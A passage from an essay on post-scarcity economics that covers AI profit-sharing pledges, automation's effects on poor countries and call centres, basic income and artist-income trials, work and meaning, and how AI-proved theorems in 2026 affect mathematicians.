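At the other extreme, people could rely on the generosity of the rich. Trammell and Ho imagine owners who value one another's cooperation and withhold it from any owner who doesn't give something to the rest of the population every year. This arrangement could last indefinitely without any law. But a shock could end it, or the owners could agree on new terms, and the bookkeeper would have no say. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

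### Promises that companies make in advance

A company could instead bind itself to share its profits before it earns them. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the Windfall Clause. An AI developer that signed it would promise to give away a set share of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy.

For example, a company might owe nothing until its yearly profit passed 1 percent of world output, now about $1.2 trillion, and then owe a fifth of any profit above that. If it earned $2.4 trillion, it would owe $240 billion, or about $29 for each person in the world.

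Owners might accept such a promise now because they doubt they will ever have to keep it. But if the profits did arrive, the company might be richer than most governments, and someone would have to force it to pay. It could also try to move the profits to a related company that had never signed.

AI developers have made other promises instead, and OpenAI has already dropped one. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its nonprofit parent. The Astral Codex Ten essay called this about as socially responsible as an AI company could get, and objected when OpenAI announced plans to abandon it. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, before the cap had redirected any money, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company. Under the old terms, almost all the profit from an enormous success would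 have gone to the nonprofit.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund doesn't depend on a windfall. It holds about 5 percent of the company, a stake worth about $82 billion at the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, or roughly $10 for each person in the world. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund "might explore" giving money to "specific populations", but that AI companies have not yet settled who will choose the recipients or how open the process will be. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. According to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), this exempts it from the yearly spending minimum and public tax filings that apply to nonprofit foundations.

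Other promises cover only one country. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Musk has promised to give a share of SpaceX "to every kid in America" next year, which would leave out most of the world's children.

### Countries that grew by selling cheap labour

Over the past fifty years, poor countries have caught up most successfully by making goods for rich ones. Korinek and Stiglitz recall that advisers once told South Korea to specialise in rice. The country built factories instead, first exporting goods that took a lot of cheap labour, then more complex products as its people learned.

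Labour-replacing machines weaken this strategy. Suppose a shirt takes an hour to sew, and a worker earns $20 an hour in a rich country and $2 in a poor one. A clothing company that moves production to the poor country saves $18 in wages on each shirt, more than enough to cover shipping. If a machine can sew the shirt for $1 anywhere, the company no longer has a reason to move there for the labour. To compete with the machine, a worker would have to accept less than $1 an hour.

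Korinek and Stiglitz describe the danger to a crowded country with little farmland that pays for imported food with its exports. If export prices fall far enough, factory wages may no longer buy enough to eat. They think China has already moved beyond cheap labour and could be among the winners, but that AI could stop or reverse the progress of many other countries.

Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion about full automation. Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, because imported equipment and know-how made their workers much more productive. If production no longer depends on workers, each country's income will depend roughly on how much capital it started with. Oil and minerals will help a few countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

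The same AI system could have opposite effects on workers in rich and poor countries. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) models how the outcome depends on what people already know. In a rich country, the AI may take over routine office work and push people towards harder problems. It may be better than most local experts in a poor country, in which case it takes over the harder problems and pushes people towards routine work.

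### Call centres

In 2021 Korinek and Stiglitz hoped that some developing countries could grow by exporting services such as call centres, but they warned that work companies can easily send abroad may also be easy to automate.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after never doing so in the previous 62 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centres used to grow at about the same pace as other office work, but since the launch of ChatGPT they have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing.

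Growth in other office jobs hasn't helped most of the workers who leave their jobs. In middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of workers who change jobs move into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

The reported trend is the opposite in the Philippines, one of the largest centres of the industry. Its contact centres and related office services employ 1.68 million people, according to an industry association cited in Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). In the Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan puts the increase in 2025 at about 60,000 workers.

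Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total includes office work other than answering calls, and it covers 2025, whereas Revelio's steepest fall came later. Philippine companies may also be winning business from more expensive countries while the industry as a whole shrinks. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune (2026) that growth could also come from companies hiring abroad more easily when AI removes language barriers. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 percent.

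Punongbayan interprets the growth cautiously, since employment might have risen faster without AI. In a 2025 study he cites, AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. If everyone in an industry became that much more productive, it would need 15 percent more business just to keep its staff. The wider Philippine outsourcing industry has already cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan sees this partly as correcting an overambitious goal, and notes that American proposals to bring call centres home could also discourage hiring.

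Call centres haven't collapsed, but they no longer look like a dependable way for a poor country to grow. Although Revelio's figures don't separate AI from other causes, they show the industry falling behind other office work in the same countries, which an ordinary slowdown would not easily explain.

### Which country can tax the gain?

When the winners and losers live in the same country, its government can tax the winners and pay the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this across borders, and that governments care mostly about their own citizens.

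Suppose an accounting firm in São Paulo pays a local bookkeeper $100 for a job, and a foreign AI agent could do it at a cost of $10. If the agent's supplier and the firm split the $90 saving equally, the firm pays $55. The firm and its customers gain $45 and the bookkeeper loses $100, so Brazilians as a group are $55 worse off if she finds no other work. If an American firm used an American agent, the $55 would stay in the country, where the government could tax it.

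*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) builds this into a model of a whole economy. Once wages have fallen to the lowest level people will accept, wider use of foreign agents in local services reduces the country's income unless the agents also become cheaper. With figures based on Brazil's accounts, wider use also reduces the country's output at constant prices whenever suppliers keep more than about 15 percent of the saving, even if the agents cost almost nothing to run. The threshold is higher for exporters, at about 66 percent, because lower costs let them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for the agents.

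Residents may still afford more if the agents make services cheap enough. Low prices depend on competition between suppliers, which has been strong so far. But Levy Yeyati warns that local skills may fade while firms rely on agents, and suppliers can then charge more when contracts are renewed.

Brazil can at least tax the purchase, since it takes place in Brazil. But if an American bank replaces a Filipino call-center worker with American software, the Philippine government has nothing to tax. The gain goes to the bank, its customers and the software company, and the United States collects any tax on it.

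Korinek and Stiglitz propose dividing a multinational's worldwide profits between countries by a formula, so that the company can't report them in a tax haven. They concede that a formula based on sales alone might disadvantage developing countries. Such a formula would do nothing for the Filipino, because the sales are in America. They also favour a global minimum tax on companies. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15 percent minimum in 2021, but in June 2025 the G7 governments backed an exemption from its main rules for groups with an American parent, and many of the leading AI developers are American.

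Countries could find it harder to cooperate on taxing capital as machines become more productive. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who owns equal amounts of capital in two countries and, after one raises its tax, puts all new investment into the other. If capital returns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At 100 percent, this takes less than a year. A tax haven might eventually outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. However, Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make it easier to monitor agreements and hold governments to them.

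The boldest proposal is a basic income that covers everyone in the world equally. Korinek and Stiglitz say they would greatly welcome one, though they think creating jobs should come first for now. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the tax on capital income could pay each American $9,600 a year, or each of the world's 8.3 billion people about $400. In a poor country, $400 buys perhaps two or three times as much, so someone with no other income would end up close to the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

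American voters would have to give up about $9,200 each to make that possible. This tax would raise money equal to 7.4 percent of American output and send nearly all of it abroad. In 2024, the main donor countries gave about a third of 1 percent of their national income in aid.

Economic growth would make it easier to afford sharing income worldwide. Paying everyone in the world $1,000 a year would cost about 7 percent of world output today, but only 0.7 percent if output grew tenfold. Since 1970, the United Nations has asked rich countries to give that same share of their national income in aid, and most have never given that much.

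### Cheap doctors and teachers

Poor countries could still gain a lot from AI without any transfers. The World Health Organization projects a shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries, and UNESCO estimates that schools will need 44 million more teachers. In a village that has never had a doctor, an AI that gives medical advice doesn't take anyone's job. Korinek and Stiglitz see opportunities in health care, education and farming, including software that could help farmers adapt their methods to local soil and weather. They expect that governments will have to pay for much of the development, because private clinics and farms are often too small to afford it.

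Early evidence from medicine is promising. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians who had an AI system checking their decisions made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. But patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result. The study also tested AI only as an aid to trained staff, so it doesn't show what would happen in places without them.

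Sharing AI through open-weight models needs no treaty. A health ministry in a poor country can use nearly the same AI as a hospital in Boston. But it still needs electricity and internet connections, and about a quarter of the world's people were offline in 2025.

Patients also need treatment after a correct diagnosis. Many poor countries import their drugs and equipment and have to earn foreign currency to pay for them. The Philippine outsourcing industry earned $40 billion in 2025. If AI takes over that work, Filipinos may get excellent medical advice for almost nothing while their country finds it harder to pay for the treatment.

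## What people do when they no longer have to work

If the bookkeeper gets a secure income from some mixture of shares and public payments, then according to the post-scarcity argument she will work less and spend the extra time on something she values for its own sake, such as mathematics. No whole society has tried this, but there is evidence on both parts of the prediction, because people in rich countries have far more money than their grandparents had, and some have received money without working for it.

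### Hours of work since Keynes

Since Keynes forecast a fifteen-hour week, output per head in Britain has already grown more than fourfold, which is within the range he predicted. Yet the average British worker works 31.8 hours a week, according to Trading Economics' *United Kingdom Average Weekly Hours*.

He was right that working hours would fall. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours worked per person have fallen by a little under half a percent a year across 25 countries since 1870. At that rate, working time halves in about 150 years. The United States looks like an exception, because its hours per person did not fall overall after 1950.

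Higher pay affects working hours in two opposite ways. If the bookkeeper's pay rises from $20 to $40 an hour, she has a reason to work more, because an afternoon off costs her twice as much in lost wages. Economists call this the substitution effect. But she can also earn her old income in half the time, so she may choose to work less, which is called the income effect. Boppart and Krusell argue that the income effect has been slightly stronger for as long as the records go back.

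In one model of working hours, if productivity and pay rise by a factor *g*, hours change by a factor of *g* to the power −*ν* and consumption by *g* to the power 1 − *ν*. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year, the historical fall in hours implies a *ν* of about 0.23. At that value, people work about 15 percent less and buy about 70 percent more each time pay doubles.

At that value, pay would have to rise about 26-fold for hours to fall from 31.8 to 15. This would take about 165 years at 2 percent growth, or 23 years at 15.4 percent, the rate in the extreme scenario for 2030. The answer depends heavily on how strongly people respond to higher pay. Boppart and Krusell cite an older comparison of 18 countries that found a weaker response, and on that estimate output per head would have to grow more than a thousandfold.

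The calculation also assumes that pay keeps up with productivity, so even the first part of the prediction depends on who gets the gains. *How much we work*, a shorter VoxEU account by the same two economists, gives stagnant wages for most workers as one reason American hours stopped falling after about 1980, along with tax cuts and more women taking paid jobs. If AI raises output while the bookkeeper's pay stays flat, she has no more reason to cut her hours than the workers with stagnant wages had.

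Workers have also had to fight for shorter hours. *Past and future trajectories for labour hours* (WID.world, 2025) summarises a World Inequality Lab study, which finds that the average worker's hours worldwide fell from about 3,200 a year in 1800 to about 2,100 now. People took 35 to 40 percent of the productivity gain as free time and the rest as output. The researchers attribute much of the fall in hours to trade unions and working-class parties, which will have less leverage if employers need fewer workers.

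Keynes's forecast of shorter working hours looks more accurate when hours are averaged over a whole life, because people now start work later and many live for decades after they stop. *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock*, from the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse, estimates that a male student aged 20 will average roughly 20 hours of work a week over his lifetime, compared with more than 40 for his counterpart in 1930. That is a fall of about half, whereas Keynes expected two thirds. The figures leave out women, who have moved into paid work over the same period.

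The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to push leisure even later in life. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) says he is working much harder because of AI, since people who learn to use it early will get ahead of those who don't. This is the substitution effect again, and it could keep working hours high for years in occupations where AI makes people more productive. People whose work AI has already taken over don't have this incentive to work more.

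### Cash, lottery prizes and lost jobs

The best American evidence on unearned income comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund. The trial gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024, last revised September 2025). Participants were between 21 and 40, and their households had an average income of about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 percent.

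Recipients worked a little less. Their employment rate was 3.9 percentage points lower than the control group's, and they worked one to two fewer hours a week. Their partners cut back by about as much. For each dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less.

The researchers had people record their time in a phone app diary, in 15-minute steps. Recipients spent most of the time they freed from work on leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in the time recipients spent on childcare, exercise or improving themselves. There was no significant effect on how many people gained a degree, although younger recipients may have studied a little more. Recipients were more interested in starting a business than the control group but no more likely to have done so. They reported feeling better in the first year, but their well-being then fell back to the control group's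 level.

These results are discouraging for anyone who expects a secure income to lead straight to self-cultivation. But $1,000 a month is too little for most people to live on, and the recipients knew it would stop after three years, so giving up a career for it would have been a large risk. An extra hour and a half a week is also too little time to learn mathematics.

Other trials have had mixed results on whether people work less. A review by the American Enterprise Institute, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), counts at least 122 American pilots since 2017. In the 30 randomised ones with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Only four of those 30 had as many as 500 recipients, so small trials account for much of that average. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients*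 (2026) argues that cash strengthens employment, but the organisation campaigns for such payments, and its memo mixes randomised trials with weaker evidence such as participants' own accounts.

Lottery winners keep their money, so studying them avoids one weakness of the pilots, whose payments ended after three years. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied a large sample of Swedish players. Winners' earnings fell at once and stayed lower by roughly 1 percent of the prize each year, a modest drop that hardly varied with age, education or sex. The economists estimate that over a lifetime, a 20-year-old gives up 17 cents of earnings for each extra dollar, while a 60-year-old gives up 4 cents because they have fewer working years left.

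Americans seem to respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) finds that a winning household earns about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. It also pays 10 cents less in tax on its earnings, so it has 60 cents more to spend. At that rate, someone living alone on the $9,600 dividend from the extreme scenario would earn about $4,800 a year less. At the rate in the OpenResearch trial, they would earn about $2,800 less. Most people in these studies who could afford to work less kept working nearly as much as before.

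In *Time Use During the Great Recession* (2013), Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis studied how people use their time when they lose work involuntarily, by comparing American states where paid work fell a lot with states where it fell less. For every ten hours of work that people lost, they spent about three more on cooking, cleaning, repairs and other work at home, and about five more on leisure, mostly sleep and television. They spent another 12 to 36 minutes looking for a job, and much of the remainder on childcare, education and their own health.

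These people had lost their income as well as their work, and most expected to find another job soon. That may help explain why they turned to sleep and television rather than philosophy, since few people would start a ten-year project in those circumstances.

All of this evidence also comes from societies in which most adults had jobs, and free time is worth less when everyone else is busy. The sociologists Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found in 2014 that unemployed Americans' mood improves at weekends almost as much as workers' does, although their time is no freer on a Saturday than on a Tuesday. They attribute much of this to having other people around. If nobody had to work, people could find others to play music or study with all week, and schools might prepare children for something besides employment. A trial that pays a few thousand people can't reproduce these changes or the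 possible drawbacks, such as the effect on children of never seeing an adult keep regular hours.

### Paying people who already have a vocation

Ireland has come closer than any other country to testing the second part of the prediction. From August 2022 to February 2026 it paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and arts workers, chosen at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants. About 1,000 of the others served as a control group. New York ran a similar scheme, paying 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months. In *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, Noonan and Woronkowicz (2026) evaluated the New York scheme by matching recipients with similar applicants who had missed out, a weaker method than a simple random draw.

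| Compared with artists who weren't paid | Ireland, after two years | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours on art | +11 | +3.9 |
| Weekly hours on other work | −3.5 | −2.4 |
| Earnings from art | Higher | Lower |
| Earnings from other work | Lower | Lower |

Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025) reports that the Irish artists who received the payments also completed an average of 3.9 more pieces in six months than the control group. Fifty-four percent of recipients reported feeling downhearted or depressed, compared with 75 percent of the control group. Sanders and Piggott (2026) report in *What happens when you give artists free money?* that recipients earned about €500 more a month from art and €280 less from other jobs, and drew €100 less in benefits.

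The economist David Throsby predicted this kind of shift in 1994. Most labour economics treats work as something unpleasant that people do for pay, but in Throsby's model an artist enjoys making art and takes other jobs only to pay the bills. For example, if a painter has 40 working hours a week, needs $700, and earns $10 an hour painting and $25 an hour at a bar, she can paint for 20 hours. If she gets $230 a week from elsewhere, she needs to earn only $470 and can paint for about 35 hours. The New York artists got about that much and added only four hours, so they must have used much of the money for things they had been going without.

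The Irish result is much larger, and some of it is hard to account for. Recipients spent 11 more hours a week on art but only 3.5 fewer on other jobs, so the other 7.5 must have come out of rest, family life or housework, unless recipients overstated their hours. They may have, since they reported their own time and knew that the government was deciding whether to continue the scheme. Part of the gap also opened because some of the control group stopped working in the arts. The share of the control group that had done no arts work in the previous six months rose from 6 percent to 13.5 percent in two years, while the share of recipients stayed at around 5 percent.

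Even with these limitations, the trial is good evidence that people who have a vocation will follow it if someone covers their living costs. But everyone in it was already an artist, so it doesn't show how many people in other jobs would become artists.

Ireland has since made the scheme permanent, but each artist will get the money for only three years, after which 2,000 others will take their place (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*). More than 10,000 people applied, and officials have to decide which of them count as artists. Of the 166 who appealed against a rejection, 150 have lost so far. A universal income would not require officials to decide who is an artist, but it would cost far more.

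### Who gets far enough to have a vocation

People can only follow a vocation they have had the chance to discover and train for. Mathematics offers an unusually good way to study this because teenagers from about a hundred countries sit the same exam every year, the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth a total of 42 points.

*Invisible Geniuses* (2020), by Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, traces the later careers of 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point they scored was associated with about 2.6 percent more published mathematics papers and 4.5 percent more citations. Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries published 34 percent fewer papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than those from high-income countries.

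Contestants from poorer countries were less likely than those from richer countries to take a doctorate in mathematics, and less likely to take it at a leading department. A difference in ability is unlikely to explain this, since they had already shown as teenagers that they could do very hard mathematics, often after less coaching than their rivals. Some may have preferred engineering or business, but that preference is partly about money, since a talented graduate whose parents depend on her has a strong reason to choose the better-paid career. Advocates of post-scarcity hope to free people like her from that pressure.

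Wealth also makes a large difference within a rich country. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and three colleagues linked American patents to tax records covering 1.2 million inventors. Children of the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Maths scores at about age eight explained less than a third of that gap. Among children with top marks, those from rich families were still much more likely to become inventors.

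The economists think contact with inventors explains a good deal of this. Children who grew up in a place with many inventors in a particular technology were more likely to patent in that technology, even if they lived elsewhere as adults. Girls were more likely to do so if the local inventors included women, but local male inventors had no such effect on them. Good schools or rich neighbours might make a child more inventive in general, but they wouldn't easily produce an effect specific to one technology and to the inventors' gender. Bell and his colleagues calculate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth.

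Both studies support the hope behind the post-scarcity argument, because they find that much talent goes unused for lack of money, teaching or contact. They also imply that fulfilling this hope depends on who gets the income and when. An income that reaches only Americans does nothing for a gifted teenager in a poor country. A bookkeeper who gets her first dividend at 45 may come to love mathematics, but the children in Bell's study got most of their advantage before they applied for a job. AI tutors could supply some of the missing teaching at low cost, but it is unclear whether they can replace a neighbour who is an inventor.

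### Being needed

Some people object that free time, however well people use it, can't replace the feeling that others rely on their work. The classic evidence is from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed in 1929 and left most families without a wage. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers read less than before, despite having unlimited free time. Between 1929 and 1931, loans from the workers' library fell by about half, although it had stopped charging for them. Many families were also short of food, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

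*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam et al., 2022) reports an experiment that separated the effect of work from the effect of income. It divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One had paid work, another received the same money without working, and the third served as a control. Work improved well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66 percent of those who had the work were willing to continue for a while without pay. The refugees were very poor and had little else to do in the camps, which probably made any job more attractive. Still, people who badly need money don't usually work unpaid unless they get something else from the work.

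Whether enough wealth could make up for not being needed depends on how readily one substitutes for the other. Suppose a person's well-being depends equally on what she can buy and on how much others need her, and both stand at 1 today. AI then raises the first to 10 and cuts the second to 0.25. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, her well-being rises to about 3.4. If it is 0.5, her well-being falls to about 0.49, and no further increase in wealth could lift it above 0.5. Nobody has measured this elasticity, and it surely differs from person to person.

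The usual reply is that retired people manage well without jobs. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found support for this in German survey data. When long-term unemployed people reached retirement, their life satisfaction rose markedly, even though they had no more to do than before. The economists' explanation is that nobody expects pensioners to work. If they are right, much of the misery of unemployment comes from being expected to have a job, and that part would fade in a society where hardly anyone worked.

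Cowen argues instead that people will have too much meaning for quite a long time, because they will have to rebuild every institution around AI. This is a reasonable guess about the coming decades, when people will have to decide how courts and schools should use AI. It applies less well to a world where AI does that work too, and Cowen allows that people might eventually pass the time with a flute or a sheep.

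Hobbies show that people can care about doing something without being the best at it or getting paid for it. A gardener doesn't mind that a farm grows tomatoes more cheaply. A retired nurse has already spent forty years helping patients, and her grandchildren may still need her. But someone who wanted to become a nurse because sick people needed help, and who learns at twenty that machines look after them better, has lost a chance to be needed that a hobby may not replace.

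## Pure mathematics once AI can prove theorems

Proving theorems is also cognitive work, and in 2026 AI took over a good deal of it. If the bookkeeper took up mathematics today, she would be doing work that AI is already automating.

### What AI proved in 2026

| Month | Result | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about how often one distance can occur among points on a plane | An OpenAI model |
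| July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in algebra | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with AI |
| September | Proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force | OpenAI's agents |
| November | Proof that they can break down without one | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude |
| November | Exact value of the matrix multiplication exponent, which measures how hard it is to multiply large tables of numbers | OpenAI |

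Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used a Wikipedia list to count the famous open problems people solved each year. They solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI. However, one of the thirteen is a candidate theory of quantum gravity, not a theorem.

Under the Riemann hypothesis, prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that every living mathematician grew up with it as an open question. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent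 programs had checked it. Nobody has read the whole proof. Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages.

### What a mathematician may want

People do mathematics for several reasons, and AI affects each of them differently.

| What people want | Effect of AI so far | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The pleasure of thinking | Leaves it alone for most people | Free time |
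| Understanding | Adds to it, once someone explains the proofs | Free time and perhaps an AI subscription |
| Being first | Takes most of it away | More and more computing |
| A community | Helps some and disrupts others | Little money online, much more for departments and conferences |
| A salary | Threatens it | Somebody else's money |

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked at OpenAI, writes in *Math after AI* (2026) that for a long time his favourite activity was thinking about mathematical questions in front of a blank sheet of paper. AI doesn't stop anyone from doing this. Students have always worked on problems that other people solved long ago, and many enjoy it. Barak also points out that chess is thriving, although computers play it far better than people do.

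The pleasure is easier to lose for people who need the answer to be unknown, or who care that a person found it. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who marvels at the human brains behind the papers she reads. She compares AI-generated mathematics to an album of AI-generated songs from her favourite band, which she wouldn't buy. Professionals like Yu probably lose more than amateurs do. If the bookkeeper starts learning number theory at 45, mathematicians will already know nearly everything she works out for herself, with or without AI.

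AI's effect on understanding is mixed, because a correct proof may not help anyone understand the result. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in computer-checked proofs, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that mathematicians use proofs to confirm their discoveries, and that producing proofs is not the main purpose of mathematics.

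The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, follows a problem through five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually it becomes part of the standard theory in textbooks. The number of solved problems used to be a fair measure of overall progress, because people who solved one usually developed a technique and taught it to others. AI can now add to that number without anyone developing or teaching a technique. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and putting results into their best form. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that people shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

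Mathematicians began working through the Riemann proof within days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though it still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove in ordinary mathematical language.

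AI systems drafted much of this material too. Tao finds that they explain trivial steps at length and rush through the interesting ones, and he worries that very polished writing hides which steps are hard. If these systems get better at explaining mathematics, anyone who wants to understand it will benefit, but mathematicians who hoped to earn a living by explaining AI's proofs will face competition from AI.

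Of mathematicians' motives, AI most undermines the wish to be first to prove a theorem. Credit for being first is a positional good, so machines can't make more of it, but they can prove a theorem before any person does. After the Navier–Stokes result in September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he never expects to prove another theorem because someone actually needs him to (Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). At a panel at MIT in November, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said it shouldn't matter who is first, and Michael Hopkins of Harvard replied that people will still want to be pioneers (WebWire's *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, 2026).

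Kra is right that competition has costs. Barak recalls that sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians kept their formula for cubic equations secret because they won jobs through equation-solving duels. But Hopkins is probably right about what motivates people, and young mathematicians can't stop caring about priority while employers still care about it.

Barak thinks the importance of a community of peers has stayed constant from Archimedes to today. AI has brought some people together. When Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page argument for the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. Few journals could have found that many people to referee it. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and a step that assumed something equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

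*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes a less happy case. Volunteers had spent almost two years preparing a computer-checked proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. A company called Math Inc. contributed for a while, then finished the proof in secret. Nobody doubted the theorem was true. The volunteers wanted to understand it better and build tools for later projects, and they feared that people would lose interest once a company declared the work done. Math Inc. has since cooperated on sharing the credit and promised to help improve the code.

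### The case for refusing AI mathematics

Some mathematicians think their profession should have nothing to do with AI. Max Weinreich, whom Barak quotes, calls for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". He wants departments to adopt anti-AI policies for student work, reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. *The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics* (Abbes and Miller, 2026) compares AI companies to a colonial power that extracts value from a territory and has no interest in developing it. It argues that even a fraction of what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes would have done more good if spent on human mathematicians.

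Tao doesn't reject AI, but he has given its critics one of their better arguments. In a passage that Matt Baker quotes, he says that pure mathematicians pose problems because people who try to solve them tend to come up with new ideas, and seldom because they badly want the answer. If AI supplies the answer early and nobody can see how it got there, mathematics as a whole may be worse off.

Training raises a similar concern. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), one young mathematician recalls that their first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed. The beginner learned a great deal from doing them and gained a mentor. AI could easily do those calculations now, but a beginner would then miss out on both the learning and the mentor.

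Barak replies that anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics can't ignore a true result just because a machine found it. He also asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a theorem proved with AI. These are good objections to keeping AI out of the whole field, but they are weaker against protecting part of it. Schools still teach arithmetic to children who own calculators, and Tao himself favours tight limits on AI in training. Reserving jobs for people who avoid AI is harder, because a department needs money to create a job.

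### Who has paid mathematicians

Mathematicians and scientists have lived on many kinds of income. Barak lists patrons, such as King Hiero for Archimedes, the Abbasid caliphs for al-Khwarizmi and the Medici for Galileo. Others had day jobs, like Pierre de Fermat, who worked in law, or private wealth, like Charles Darwin. States began paying people for pure research only in the seventeenth century, through royal academies and later research universities.

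Fermat is an encouraging example for the post-scarcity argument because he did some of the best mathematics of his century in his spare time. A secure income could give many more people that chance. But Fermat earned his living from cognitive work, which AI would automate, so his successors would need another source of income.

Today universities pay mathematicians' salaries and let other mathematicians judge their work, mostly by its theorems. David Bessis, a former research mathematician, calls this the "theorem economy". In April 2026, he warned that within a year an AI company might spend a few billion dollars of computing on the Riemann hypothesis and produce a proof two million lines long. The proof arrived after seven months and was more than eight times as long. *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes the fall of that economy as "both a first-order disaster and a near-miracle".

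Theorems were good credentials because they were hard to produce, and solving an open problem was the easiest way for mathematicians to show they had done something new. A hiring committee could judge candidates by where they had published, without understanding the papers. Once anyone can get a new theorem by paying for computing, a list of theorems is much weaker evidence that a candidate can do mathematics.

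Theorems never brought in most of the money, though. According to Avigad, universities employ mathematicians partly because some students want to major in mathematics, but more because engineering, business and computer science students need mathematics courses. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of research is human understanding, and that nobody has ever paid for it directly.

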